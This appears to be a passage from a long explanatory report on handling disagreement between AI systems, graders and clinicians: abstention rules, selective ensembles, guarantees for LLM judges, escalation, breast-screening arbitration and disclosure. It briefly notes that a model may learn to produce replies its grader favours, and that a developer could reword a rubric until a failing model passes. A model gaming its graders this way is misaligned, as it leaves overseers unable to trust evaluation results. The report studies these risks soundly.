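Some evaluators publish separate results for each grader, as Huang and colleagues did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) does this for a defence against harmful requests because its graders' verdicts were only moderately correlated. Separate results show which conclusions depend on the grader. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), a second model regraded 207 runs. The top two systems stayed on top, but the order in the middle was uncertain. Both graders relied on the same automated analysis of the agents' code, so a mistake in that analysis would have skewed both sets of grades.

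Comparing graders can also expose a faulty one. In DeShong, Kannan and colleagues' *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), one of five graders flagged a dental coaching model for inventing facts, and none of the others agreed. The disagreement is a good reason to check that grader's finding, but the grader could still have been right.

When graders disagree because they interpret a rule differently, evaluators can rewrite the rule. The best direct evidence that this helps comes from Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They found that a grader may report a violation when it checks one rule but miss it when the same rule is part of a longer list. For instance, Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that a reply recommending melatonin for a ten-year-old broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but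 found no violation when it had the full set of rules. Clarifying the rules and further training the grader each improved consistency, but telling it to reason in a structured way did not reliably help.

Human graders benefit from clearer rules too. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), two people grading student exams disagreed partly because one averaged the marks for each part and the other used the lowest mark. Applying one method throughout halved their disagreement.

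A clearer rubric can still lead graders to agree on the wrong verdict, so evaluators should check the revised rubric against fresh human labels. They should also regrade every model with it and publish what they changed. Otherwise, a developer whose model narrowly failed could keep rewording the rubric until the model passed.

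## When should the systems give no answer?

A clearer rubric settles some disagreements between graders, and cleaner data settle some between DNA programs, but many will remain. An institution can adopt a rule under which the systems return no verdict on some cases, so that nobody has to choose between conflicting answers. Researchers call this abstention. The share of cases that still get a verdict is the answer rate.

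Abstaining isn't free. Somebody else has to look at the case, or the patient has to wait, or the chatbot's reply goes ungraded.

### Chow's rule

In 1970 Chow worked out when abstaining is worth the cost. A system should answer only if the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the version for two possible answers. Let p be the chance that a patient has the disease, count every error as 1, and let c be the cost of abstaining. Then:

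- if p is above 1 − c, report the disease
- if p is below c, report no disease
- otherwise, abstain

As before, the expected loss from reporting the disease is 1 − p. If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error (c = 0.2), the system should answer only when p is above 80% or below 20%. If c is 0.5 or more, it should always answer, because the more likely of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

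The rule is easy to adapt when a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm. If c is measured in false alarms, the system should clear the patient only if p is below c/R. With R at 19 and c at 0.2, it would abstain whenever the chance of disease was between about 1% and 80%.

Under this rule, the systems sometimes answer when they disagree and abstain when they agree. Take the two 90% systems from earlier, with 5% of patients ill and a correlation of 0.39 between the systems' errors. When they split, the patient has a 5% chance of disease. If both kinds of error are equally bad and c is 0.2, the systems clear the patient. When both verdicts are positive, the chance of disease is 50%, so the systems abstain despite agreeing. If R is 19 instead, they abstain in both cases.

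All of this requires knowing p, which a hospital can estimate from past cases, as it would for a fixed rule. Most published methods use a stand-in for p, such as a model's own confidence or the number of models that agree.

### The price of a lower error rate

In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), language models chose the better of two chatbot replies and gave no verdict when they weren't confident enough. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the reply people had preferred. The table shows the results as the required level of agreement with people rose. The last column is derived from the two before it.

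| Target agreement | Agreement reached | Answer rate | Wrong verdicts per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100% | 266 |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 226 |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 138 |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 82 |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 31 |

Raising the target from 70% to 75% removed 86 verdicts per 1,000 pairs, and about 40 of those were wrong. Raising it from 85% to 90% removed 236, but only about 50 were wrong, so nearly four in five of the lost verdicts were correct. Chow's analysis predicts diminishing returns of this kind, according to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015).

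Chow's rule also helps to choose a row. If an abstention is 30% as bad as an error, the 85% target does the least total harm of the five. Moving to 90% would do more harm, because only about 21% of the verdicts it removes are wrong, which is below the 30% needed to justify abstaining.

### Answering only when every model agrees

The simplest rule for several models is to answer only when they all agree. Lockfisch and colleagues tried this with groups of two, five and ten of their medical imaging models. Larger groups answered less often, but their accuracy on the images they did answer mostly rose.

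In the breast ultrasound figures given earlier, each model was wrong on 11.5% of images and two models disagreed on 10.6%, so both must have been wrong on 6.2% (11.5% minus half of 10.6%). If the pair answered only when the two models agreed, it would answer 89.4% of the time and be wrong on 6.9% of its answers, compared with 11.5% for one model alone.

The same rule helps very little with the chest X-rays. Two models of that design disagreed on only 2.7% of those judgments, but even the best of the 50 models was wrong on 16.4%. A pair following the rule would answer about 97% of the time, and at least 15% of its answers would be wrong. Groups of ten also kept making consistent errors.

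Lockfisch and colleagues also measured stability, which for single models is the chance that another model gives the same answer. For groups of ten, they took the images that one group answered and checked whether a second group gave the same answer. On retinal scans, stability rose from 95.3% for single models to 97.0% for groups. On breast ultrasounds, it fell for two designs, in one case from 89.4% to 87.0%. Two unanimous groups of ten could hardly contradict each other on 13% of images, so the drop probably comes from images that the first group answered and the second didn't.

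Unanimity gets harder to reach as a group grows, because one dissenting model can block an answer that all the others give. If each model independently has a 10% chance of dissenting on a case, two models agree 82% of the time, five agree 59% of the time and ten agree 35% of the time.

### Requiring a significant majority

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proposes a rule that lets an ensemble answer despite some dissent. The rule takes the votes for the two leading answers and calculates the probability that fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly in either direction. If the probability is 5% or less, the ensemble gives the leading answer; otherwise it abstains.

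For a vote of 9 to 1, we count the sequences of ten coin flips with at most one head or at most one tail. There are 22 out of 1,024, a probability of about 0.02. For a vote of 8 to 2, we allow up to two heads or two tails, and the count rises to 112, a probability of about 0.11.

| Vote | Probability from coin flips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.02 | Answer |
| 8 to 2 | 0.11 | Abstain |
| 5 to 0 | 0.06 | Abstain |
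| 2 to 0 | 0.50 | Abstain |

Two systems can therefore never pass, even when they agree. It takes at least six.

Black and colleagues tested the rule on seven datasets, mostly from medicine and finance. Ensembles of ten models abstained on 2.6% to 5.9% of cases in six of the datasets, and on 29% in the seventh, a small set of German credit records. With 20 models, the rates fell to 1.4% to 3.6% in the six datasets and 16.5% in the German credit data. No two ensembles gave opposite answers to the same test case, whereas single models had disagreed on up to 57% of the German credit cases.

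The rule guarantees that, on any given case, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of giving an answer other than the typical one, meaning the answer that most models trained in this way would give. The typical answer can still be wrong. On a dataset of doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, ensembles of ten models answered 95% of the cases and were wrong on about three in ten of their answers, hardly better than a plain majority vote.

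The guarantee also depends on the models being random draws from a single training process. Ten products from ten companies aren't, so a 9 to 1 vote among them doesn't provide the same assurance. A hospital with two products is better off measuring how often they are right when they agree.

### A guarantee for graders

Jung and colleagues offer a guarantee about agreement with people, which is closer to what an evaluator wants. The procedure has four steps:

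1. People choose the better reply in a sample of pairs, 500 in the main experiments.
2. The grader judges the same pairs and attaches a confidence to each verdict.
3. Starting with a very strict confidence threshold, the evaluator counts how often the verdicts above it differ from people's choices. From this count, the evaluator calculates the highest true rate of disagreement that is still plausible.
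4. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last one before this upper limit exceeds the permitted rate.

Suppose the permitted rate is 10% and 300 verdicts clear the threshold. If 20 of them differ from people's choices, the upper limit is about 9% and the threshold passes. If 25 differ, the upper limit is about 11% and the threshold fails, even though the observed rate is 8.3%.

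In 1,000 runs on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement, choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate alone, without that safety margin, met the target in only 47.5% of runs. The full procedure met it in 90.8% of runs, in line with the guaranteed 90%, and answered 55.7% of the pairs.

A grader's stated confidence tends to be too high, so the team estimated confidence by prompting the model up to five times with different examples of human choices and averaging the results. Each prompt simulates a different person, and confidence is low when the simulated people disagree. The pairs on which the system abstained were also harder for real people, who agreed with the human majority 82% of the time on those pairs and 90% on the others.

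The guarantee assumes that the labelled pairs and the new ones are random draws from the same source. In the test reported in the table above, the team mildly violated this assumption by labelling replies from one set of chatbots and grading replies from another. The procedure still met each target in at least 90% of runs. This is encouraging for an evaluator whose next batch comes from an unfamiliar chatbot answering similar questions, but much less so when the replies come from a model that has learnt to produce replies the grader favours.

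Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers the average over answered pairs, not any particular pair. It also covers only choices between two replies. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) observes that the other existing guarantees for graders had this limit too. Another method, *SCOPE* (2026), keeps the error rate among accepted comparisons below a chosen level, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) raises the answer rate by giving uncertain cases a second kind of evaluation before abstaining.

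An evaluator with two graders could run the same test on the verdicts where the graders agree. The graders in *SciIntBench* would fail a 90% target on disguised requests for advice, because about a fifth of the verdicts they agreed on were probably wrong.

### When no answer works like a "no"

Simulations of abstention usually assume that when an AI gives no answer, people decide as they would have without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians. Each treated nine written cases of acute breathing failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, a model estimated the likelihood of each condition. Half the clinicians saw all its predictions. The rest saw a message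 that the model "defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

The results below cover only the predictions that the tool was set up to withhold, nearly all of them wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

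Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions. The tool still showed its predictions for the patient's other possible conditions. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have that condition, although all of them had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this.

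Experience with such tools may help. Clinicians who had used them before missed needed treatments two percentage points more often with AI than without it, compared with 13 points more often for the others. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of experience, age and profession. Clinicians may also take less care with written cases than with real patients.

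Abstaining was still probably better than showing wrong predictions. But if a bleed detector abstains by raising no flag, the scan waits in the queue as if the program had found no bleed. An abstention therefore needs its own label on the screen and its own instruction, such as to read the scan within a set time.

### Unequal effects on different groups

Abstention can also help some groups of people more than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models on five image and text datasets and let them abstain when their confidence was low. Average accuracy rose on all five, but the groups with already high accuracy gained most. In one dataset of sentence pairs, halving the answer rate raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In a set of photographs, accuracy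 for the worst-served group fell.

In their chest X-ray example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then clear patients with high confidence when they have fluid but no tube, including those not yet diagnosed. Withholding only low-confidence answers leaves these errors in place. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for every group, but that training requires knowing who belongs to which group.

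Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, were more optimistic. They trained 101 models on resampled versions of the same data and abstained unless two models picked at random would agree at least 75% of the time, which requires at least 87 of the 101 to give the same answer. With this rule, error rates differed little between groups on almost every task. On census records, the error rate was about 8% for the cases the method answered and close to 40% for those where it abstained. It abstained more often on men than on women in those records, but such differences were rare across the datasets. They add that abstaining unevenly is arguably better than making more errors about one group.

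The results probably differ largely because the datasets differ. Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which earlier research had shown that models rely on misleading shortcuts and do badly for some groups. Cooper and colleagues used common benchmarks from fairness research and large sets of mortgage records. An institution can't assume that its cases resemble either collection, so it should measure, for each group, how often the systems answer and how often those answers are wrong.

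*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that systems using confidence thresholds abstain most often on the smallest subgroups, which tend to be minorities. It proposes using evidence from the broader groups those people belong to, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent answer.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences of abstention under British law. If a lender's model abstains on applicants it is uncertain about, they wait for a loan officer while everyone else gets a faster and more consistent decision. If those applicants disproportionately share a protected characteristic such as race, the abstention rule may be unlawful indirect discrimination unless the lender can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

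Sargeant and colleagues prefer showing the uncertain prediction with a warning, which keeps everyone in the same process. They admit this may not produce better decisions. In research they cite, most overrides of a model by lenders were no better than chance or favoured already advantaged people.

So the reply from Cooper and colleagues holds only if people who get no answer then receive a decision at least as good as everyone else's, without a harmful delay.

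### If abstention becomes routine

A doctor who sees "no verdict" on every fifth scan may stop paying attention to it. Sargeant and colleagues expect this to happen with warnings unless training, workplace culture and the frequency of warnings are right. Their prediction comes from a legal analysis rather than an experiment, but it is plausible.

Staff will probably tune out abstentions sooner if few of them turn out to matter. The two 90% systems with unrelated errors would split on 18% of patients, and only one in 20 of those would be ill. Aidoc and Viz.ai split on 7.3% of scans, and about half of those showed a bleed, so staff have far more reason to take their disagreements seriously. A hospital can track the share of abstentions that turn out to matter and narrow the range in which its systems abstain if that share gets too low.

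### Which side "inconclusive" favours

Forensic examiners have argued for years about what an abstention means. Those who compare the marks that guns leave on bullets can report that a particular gun fired the bullet, that a different gun did, or that the comparison is inconclusive. *The Neglected Error* (2024) notes that there is no agreement on whether an inconclusive result counts as an error. It cites the researcher Scurich's criticism that treating such results as neutral makes examiners look more accurate than they are.

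An error rate can depend heavily on how inconclusive results are counted. Suppose an examiner compares 100 bullets with guns that didn't fire them, correctly rules out the gun 60 times, wrongly identifies it as the source once and calls the other 39 comparisons inconclusive. The error rate is 1% if inconclusive results count as correct, 1.6% if they are left out and 40% if they count as errors.

Inconclusive results can also favour one side in court. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) suggests that examiners may be reluctant to declare eliminations because of personal inclination or laboratory policy. A suspect whose gun didn't fire the bullet may then get "inconclusive" instead of a result that would clear them. DNA laboratories could also call weak likelihood ratios inconclusive. In the California drug case, STRmix's first result favoured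 the defendant by a factor of only 24, and a laboratory with that policy would have withheld it. Reporting the direction and strength of a weak result is fairer than calling it inconclusive, provided the laboratory has validated the program on samples of that kind.

Developers could benefit in a similar way from graders that abstain. Suppose two graders agree on 900 of 1,000 replies and find 45 violations among them. A developer who leaves out the other 100 can report a violation rate of 5%. Even if every agreed verdict is correct, the true rate for all 1,000 could be from 4.5% to 14.5%, and the developer should publish that range until somebody has graded the rest.

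## Who should decide a disputed case, and how?

Escalation means passing a disputed case to a person, panel or further test with the authority to settle it. This improves accuracy only if that person, panel or test is more likely to be right than the systems were, which designers often assume without checking.

### Calling in a person when two systems disagree

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proposed adding a second, separately trained system to one that makes life-critical decisions. Both do the same task, and a person takes over when their outputs differ by more than a set amount. The method doesn't require knowing how either system works, so it suits commercial products whose makers keep the details secret.

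The team first tried this with two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, on 50,000 pictures. The two disagreed on 23.3% of them. ResNet-50 alone was wrong on 25.2% of all pictures. When a person settled the disputes, the error rate fell to 10.7%. Sending a person the same number of randomly chosen pictures would have left an error rate of 19.3%, so disagreement was a good way to pick out difficult pictures.

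But no person looked at the pictures, and the calculation assumes that people would have been right every time. If they had judged 80% of the disputed pictures correctly, the overall error rate would have been 15.4%.

On the remaining 10.7% of pictures, both classifiers gave the same wrong answer. These make up 14% of the pictures they agreed on, and under this method a person would never have seen any of them. As with AI graders, somebody also needs to check a sample of the cases where the classifiers agree.

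The second test used the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot. The team trained a network to steer, using 420 hours of driving from 16 cars, and measured how far its steering differed from Autopilot's over one second. From that difference, the team predicted with 90.4% accuracy whether Autopilot would disengage in the next five seconds, either because the driver took over or because the system handed back control.

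That figure comes from a test with equal numbers of moments just before a disengagement and moments of ordinary driving. On the road, the 6,500 disengagements in the data would account for only about 2.6% of the time. If the system were wrong 9.6% of the time on both kinds of moment, about one warning in five would be followed by a disengagement, and a driver might soon learn to ignore the warnings. The team installed the system in a car and reported useful warnings in rush-hour traffic, but a demonstration can't show whether the system made driving safer.

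### How breast screening settles disagreements

Breast screening programmes routinely have two people read the same images, so they provide much better evidence about what happens after a dispute. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in Germany, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it at a consensus conference with a head radiologist, who may bring in others. The woman returns for further tests only if the group still finds the mammogram suspicious.

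Among 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites, 11.8% of examinations went to a conference, 4.2% led to a recall and 0.6% led to a cancer diagnosis. The conferences therefore dismissed nearly two in three of the cases they reviewed.

In Britain this step is called arbitration, and local rules vary. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examined how arbitration changes when AI replaces the second reader. The study used the records of 45,602 women from two London centres, after exclusions from an initial 50,000. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, while the other arbitrates every case that either reader wants to recall. Working in pairs, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. In the AI workflow, they saw the first reader's opinion and the areas that Google's program had marked (Xi and Golden, 2026, *Improving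 breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*).

The women had been screened years earlier, so the researchers knew who had developed cancer within 39 months. The rounded figures below come from the study's percentages.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that either reader flagged (of 723) | 403 | 473 |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 347 | 356 |
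| False alarms before arbitration | 3,900 | 5,300 |
| False alarms after arbitration | 1,570 | 1,440 |

With AI, the readers flagged 70 more cancers, but after arbitration the increase was only nine. Most of the cancers that arbitrators dismissed were ones doctors had originally found later, through symptoms or at the next screening three years on. Finding such cancers earlier is one of the main hopes for AI in screening.

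The arbitrators overruled the AI on 2,400 women, of whom 93 had cancer, so overruling it was usually the right decision. In 36 of the 84 cancers whose location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place, which gave the arbitrators good reason to doubt it. They could also compare the mammogram with earlier ones, which the AI couldn't do. But they also overruled it in 24 cases where it had marked the cancer correctly and nothing else.

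### Does the AI still save work?

Arbitrations rose by 53% overall, from 3,449 to 5,283. They rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the other. Ordinary readings fell by 46%, allowing for the women whose images the program couldn't process.

Warren and colleagues put the overall saving in reading time at about 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Their own counts suggest a saving of about 31% when the unprocessed images are included, since the human workflow then needs the equivalent of about 117,200 single readings and the AI workflow about 80,700. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used the same assumption and found a saving of 32%.

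The saving is large either way. An arbitration would have to take about 25 times as long as a single reading for the extra arbitrations to cancel it out. But according to the companion study, some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitrations, so a service could free up its radiographers and still run short of arbitrators.

### Do people trust a disputed AI verdict too little?

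The London study can't show whether the arbitrators would have treated the same mark differently if a person had made it. A smaller experiment, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), tested this directly. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each mammogram came with marks from a first reader. The experiment randomized whether that reader was a person or an AI program, and whether the radiologist was told which.

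The first readers made 446 errors in 1,760 readings, with each breast counted separately. The radiologists corrected 213 of these errors but changed 68 correct readings into wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, which supports having a reviewer. Nearly all the improvement came from dismissing false alarms. The radiologists found 20 cancers that the first readers had missed and dismissed 13 that the first readers had found. The AI appears to have marked all 13.

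When the first reader was wrong, the radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn the AI as a human. They also corrected the first reader more often when they knew its identity (19.1% of cases) than when they didn't (13.6%).

Reviewers should know which opinions came from AI, but the extra scrutiny this encourages can lead them to reject the AI's opinion when it is right. The experiment was small, and cancer was far more common in it than in real screening, where reviewers may be even more inclined to dismiss an alarm.

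Both studies set one program against one person. A doctor with two conflicting programs faces a slightly different problem. *The Deception of Certainty* describes it in a related context, comparing a conflict between a doctor and an AI to what philosophers call the novice/two-expert problem, in which someone must choose between experts without being able to judge their reasoning. A radiologist who can read the scan is not a novice, but a night-shift doctor with little training in head scans may be close to one and should probably pass the case on.

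### Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

If reviewers are sometimes worse than the AI, it makes little sense to send them every dispute. An alternative called learning to defer uses past cases to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right about each kind of case, then sends each new case to whichever is more likely to be right.

Suppose a program gives scans a score from 0 to 1. On past scans that scored between 0.4 and 0.6, the program was right 70% of the time and radiologists 88% of the time. On scans that scored below 0.05, the program was right 99.8% of the time and radiologists 99.5%. The system would send scans in the middle range to radiologists and let the program decide those below 0.05. If radiologists' time is scarce, the system can send them a scan only when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds a set amount.

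Chow's rule gives every abstention the same fixed penalty, whoever takes over the case, whereas learning to defer measures how well that person does. A hospital with two programs could group past cases by both programs' scores. It might then find that one program can safely decide some disputed cases, and that some cases on which the programs agree still need a radiologist.

The best-known example is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research. It chooses between an AI program's reading and the clinicians' usual process. In one scenario, using a large set of British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25%. The company tested it in what it called "hypothetical medical settings", so the result doesn't show how clinicians would behave once they knew they were receiving only the cases that were hard for the AI.

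The German programme has tested a related approach on real patients. Its software, Vara MG, tagged mammograms it classified as normal with high confidence, and raised an alert when a radiologist was about to clear one it had rated highly suspicious. It left uncertain cases to the radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that readers using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose when to use it, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment rather than random assignment.

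The two kinds of disagreement had very different outcomes:

| Disagreement | Examinations | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Program highly suspicious, radiologist about to clear | 2,233 | 204 (9.1%) |
| Program says normal, case still goes to a conference | 8,032 | 20 (0.25%) |

Cancer was at least 36 times as common when only the program flagged a case as when only the radiologist did. The true ratio may be higher, because radiologists rejected about half of the program's alerts and some of those women may also have had cancer. A screening service short of staff should therefore give much more attention to cases that only the program flags.

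The team also estimated the effect of letting the program clear every mammogram it tagged as normal, with no human reading them. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15% lower. But readers could not have found the 20 cancers in the second row, and someone has to decide whether missing them is acceptable.

Another approach is to predict disputes. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) used data from a chest X-ray program that radiologists disagreed with 6.5% of the time. It estimated that predicting those disagreements would reduce clinicians' workload slightly, by 4.8%, even if 5% of disagreements on urgent findings received a second reading. The study concluded that the predictions still raised too many false alarms.

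All these methods depend on past cases resembling new ones. If a clinic buys a new camera or its most experienced radiologist retires, the estimates of who is more likely to be right may no longer hold.

### Does a dispute require a second doctor?

Some philosophers argue that accuracy alone can't settle who should decide, because somebody must also be able to justify the decision. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement", under which another doctor must give a second opinion if an AI system contradicts the diagnosis of the doctor in charge, but no further step is needed if the system confirms it.

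Kempt and Nagel start from how doctors resolve disagreements with each other. Each gives reasons, and either may persuade the other. An AI system can't take part in that exchange, and methods for explaining its output only help the doctor to interpret it. The doctor therefore can't responsibly dismiss the system's verdict, since it may well be accurate, or adopt it without understanding the reasons for it. Kempt and Nagel compare this to a colleague who gives a conflicting opinion and dies before explaining it. They argue that the first doctor shouldn't simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good the colleague's record.

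One objection is that a system's proven accuracy is a reason to follow it. They reply that accuracy can favour one side of a disagreement but can't resolve it, and that the doctor would remain responsible for a mistake. Their point about responsibility is persuasive, but patients also care about being diagnosed correctly. If the second doctor is less accurate than the system on such cases, the rule gives patients a better explanation but makes them more likely to be misdiagnosed.

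When two AI systems give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, the doctor's conclusion will contradict one of them. Taken literally, the rule would therefore require a second doctor for every such disagreement, even when the first doctor finds the case easy.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying too. A doctor and an AI system can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. They argue that a second opinion would then be needed whether or not the two agree, which would make diagnosis slower than it was without AI. They consider this a possible reason to reject the rule.

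They are right that two systems can agree and both be wrong, but that doesn't mean another doctor must review every agreement. In the earlier example of two systems with correlated errors, two positive verdicts were wrong half the time and two negative verdicts only 0.28% of the time. A hospital could have a doctor confirm every double positive and check just a sample of the double negatives, because the risk of error is a better guide to allocating doctors' time than agreement alone.

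### Is it a contest at all?

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) reject the idea that a disagreement must have a winner. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment.

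They consider three ways to settle a disagreement between a doctor and an AI and find fault with each. Deferring to the AI ignores what the doctor learns from seeing and talking to the patient. Overruling it discards information that might have improved the decision. Asking a second doctor takes time the patient may not have, and that doctor could recommend a third treatment.

All three approaches are ways of choosing whose authority should prevail. Pozzi and colleagues point out that accepting an authority's word means setting aside other evidence, which is a bad way to treat either a program or a doctor. It is better to find out why the program and the doctor disagree. They may have different evidence, since the program has the scan but no information on how ill the patient looks. They may weigh the same evidence differently, or one may put more weight on preventing another clot and the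 other on preventing a bleed. In this case the doctor might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither had suggested at first.

This is a sensible account of treatment decisions, where a compromise is often possible. It is less helpful for deciding whether a scan shows blood, where no compromise is possible. The paper also concludes that a standard protocol for every disagreement would be undesirable, which seems right about the medical judgment itself. But a hospital can still decide in advance who reviews a dispute, how soon, and what happens in the meantime. Otherwise, the answer may depend on who is on duty.

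### What the reviewer should see first

Reviewers should usually record their own judgment before they see any AI verdict. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a summary of their proposal, Kempt and Nagel (2021) worry that a doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first may work backwards to fit it. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of clinicians making complex decisions with AI, offers some support for this worry. Clinicians who already had a plan became more confident when the AI agreed, while some without a plan adopted the AI's.

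With the German alerts, the radiologist reads the mammogram first. An alert appears only if that reading is normal and the program strongly disagrees. The program then marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist decides whether to change the reading. This order lets the radiologist form an independent opinion and still see information that could reveal a missed cancer.

Independent readings also produce better records of how each reader performs, which a hospital needs to know whose judgment to trust in a dispute. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2021) surveyed 49 British screening units and recommended in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021* that second readers not see the first reader's opinion, partly because this gives the best insight into individual performance.

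When two programs disagree, the reviewer should see both verdicts at the same time, labelled as AI, because seeing one first could bias the reviewer toward it. The reviewer should also see the marked areas and how often each program has been right in past disputes of that kind.

### A new test or a third AI

If a scan is blurred or a bleed is too faint to show, a new test will often be more useful than another reader, who would have only the same evidence. In the German programme, women whose images still look suspicious after the conference may have an ultrasound, more detailed X-rays or an MRI scan. A forensic laboratory could analyse a second sample from the same object, if there is one.

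Suppose a disputed scan has a 5% chance of showing disease. A follow-up test has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and its errors are independent of the two programs' errors. A positive result raises the chance of disease to 50%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.3%. The test is worth doing if the result would change the treatment and the test's risks and delay are acceptable.

A third AI program is cheaper, but it may share errors with the first two. It will also nearly always break the tie, which can make a dispute look settled when it isn't. Its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it would settle disputes. In *Arguing Machines*, ResNet-50 was right about 75% of all pictures but only 38% of the disputed ones. An institution should therefore test any proposed arbiter, human or AI, on past disputes with known answers. A third program that hasn't passed such a test could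 still help decide which disputes a person reviews first.

### When there are too many disputes, or too little time

The number of disputes depends partly on the programs' thresholds, so an institution can adjust the thresholds to suit the number of staff available for reviews. In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for an extra human review. Reviewers recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds.

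A stricter threshold would have flagged 896 mammograms and found 10 of the 11 cancers. Finding the eleventh therefore took 449 extra reviews, or roughly seven hours at 59 seconds each. Many people would think that worthwhile, but a centre with a long backlog might save more lives by spending those hours elsewhere.

A written limit won't by itself keep disputes from piling up. When reviewers fall behind, they should first take the cases where delay could do the most harm. The institution should also raise thresholds or add staff, because asking reviewers to work faster would hide the problem.

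When a decision can't wait for a reviewer, the institution needs to have chosen a default in advance, based on which mistake would be worse and which action is easier to undo. A disputed head scan can go to the front of the queue, but reversing the patient's blood thinners shouldn't be automatic. A developer can hold back a model while people check the disputed grades, and a laboratory can delay its DNA report. A car whose two steering systems disagree may have to slow down before the driver has worked out which is right.

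Staff also need clear rules about when they may override the default. Pozzi and colleagues warn against casual overrides, citing the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, where five people were seriously injured after a person overruled a computerised safety system.

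## Who should be told that the systems disagreed?

After a reviewer settles a disputed case, the final report may contain only the answer. For example, a radiologist who overrules one of two bleed detectors may write "no bleed", and later readers won't know that a cleared program flagged the scan.

Disclosing the disagreement could matter to the professional making the decision, the person affected by it, the two sides in a court case, and the developers and regulators responsible for the systems. They can do different things with the information, so they don't all need the same amount of detail.

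### The professional making the decision

A doctor who knows that two programs disagree can look again at the marked area or order another test, so there is little reason to hide the disagreement. It is harder to decide how much of it to show the doctor.

Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2026), in *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, propose running many different models on the same patient and keeping their disagreements instead of merging them into one answer. Their demonstration gave the same written cases to more than 30 language models and sorted each suggested diagnosis by how many models had proposed it:

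- primary, if at least 30% of the models suggested it
- alternative, if 10% to 29% did
- minority, if fewer than 10% did

Each diagnosis comes with notes on the models that suggested it, such as where their training data came from.

In the Karolinska Institutet interview *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Abtahi said a doctor would normally see only the consensus and a summary of how uncertain it is. The doctor could open the other diagnoses on request, and the full range would appear only for contested cases.

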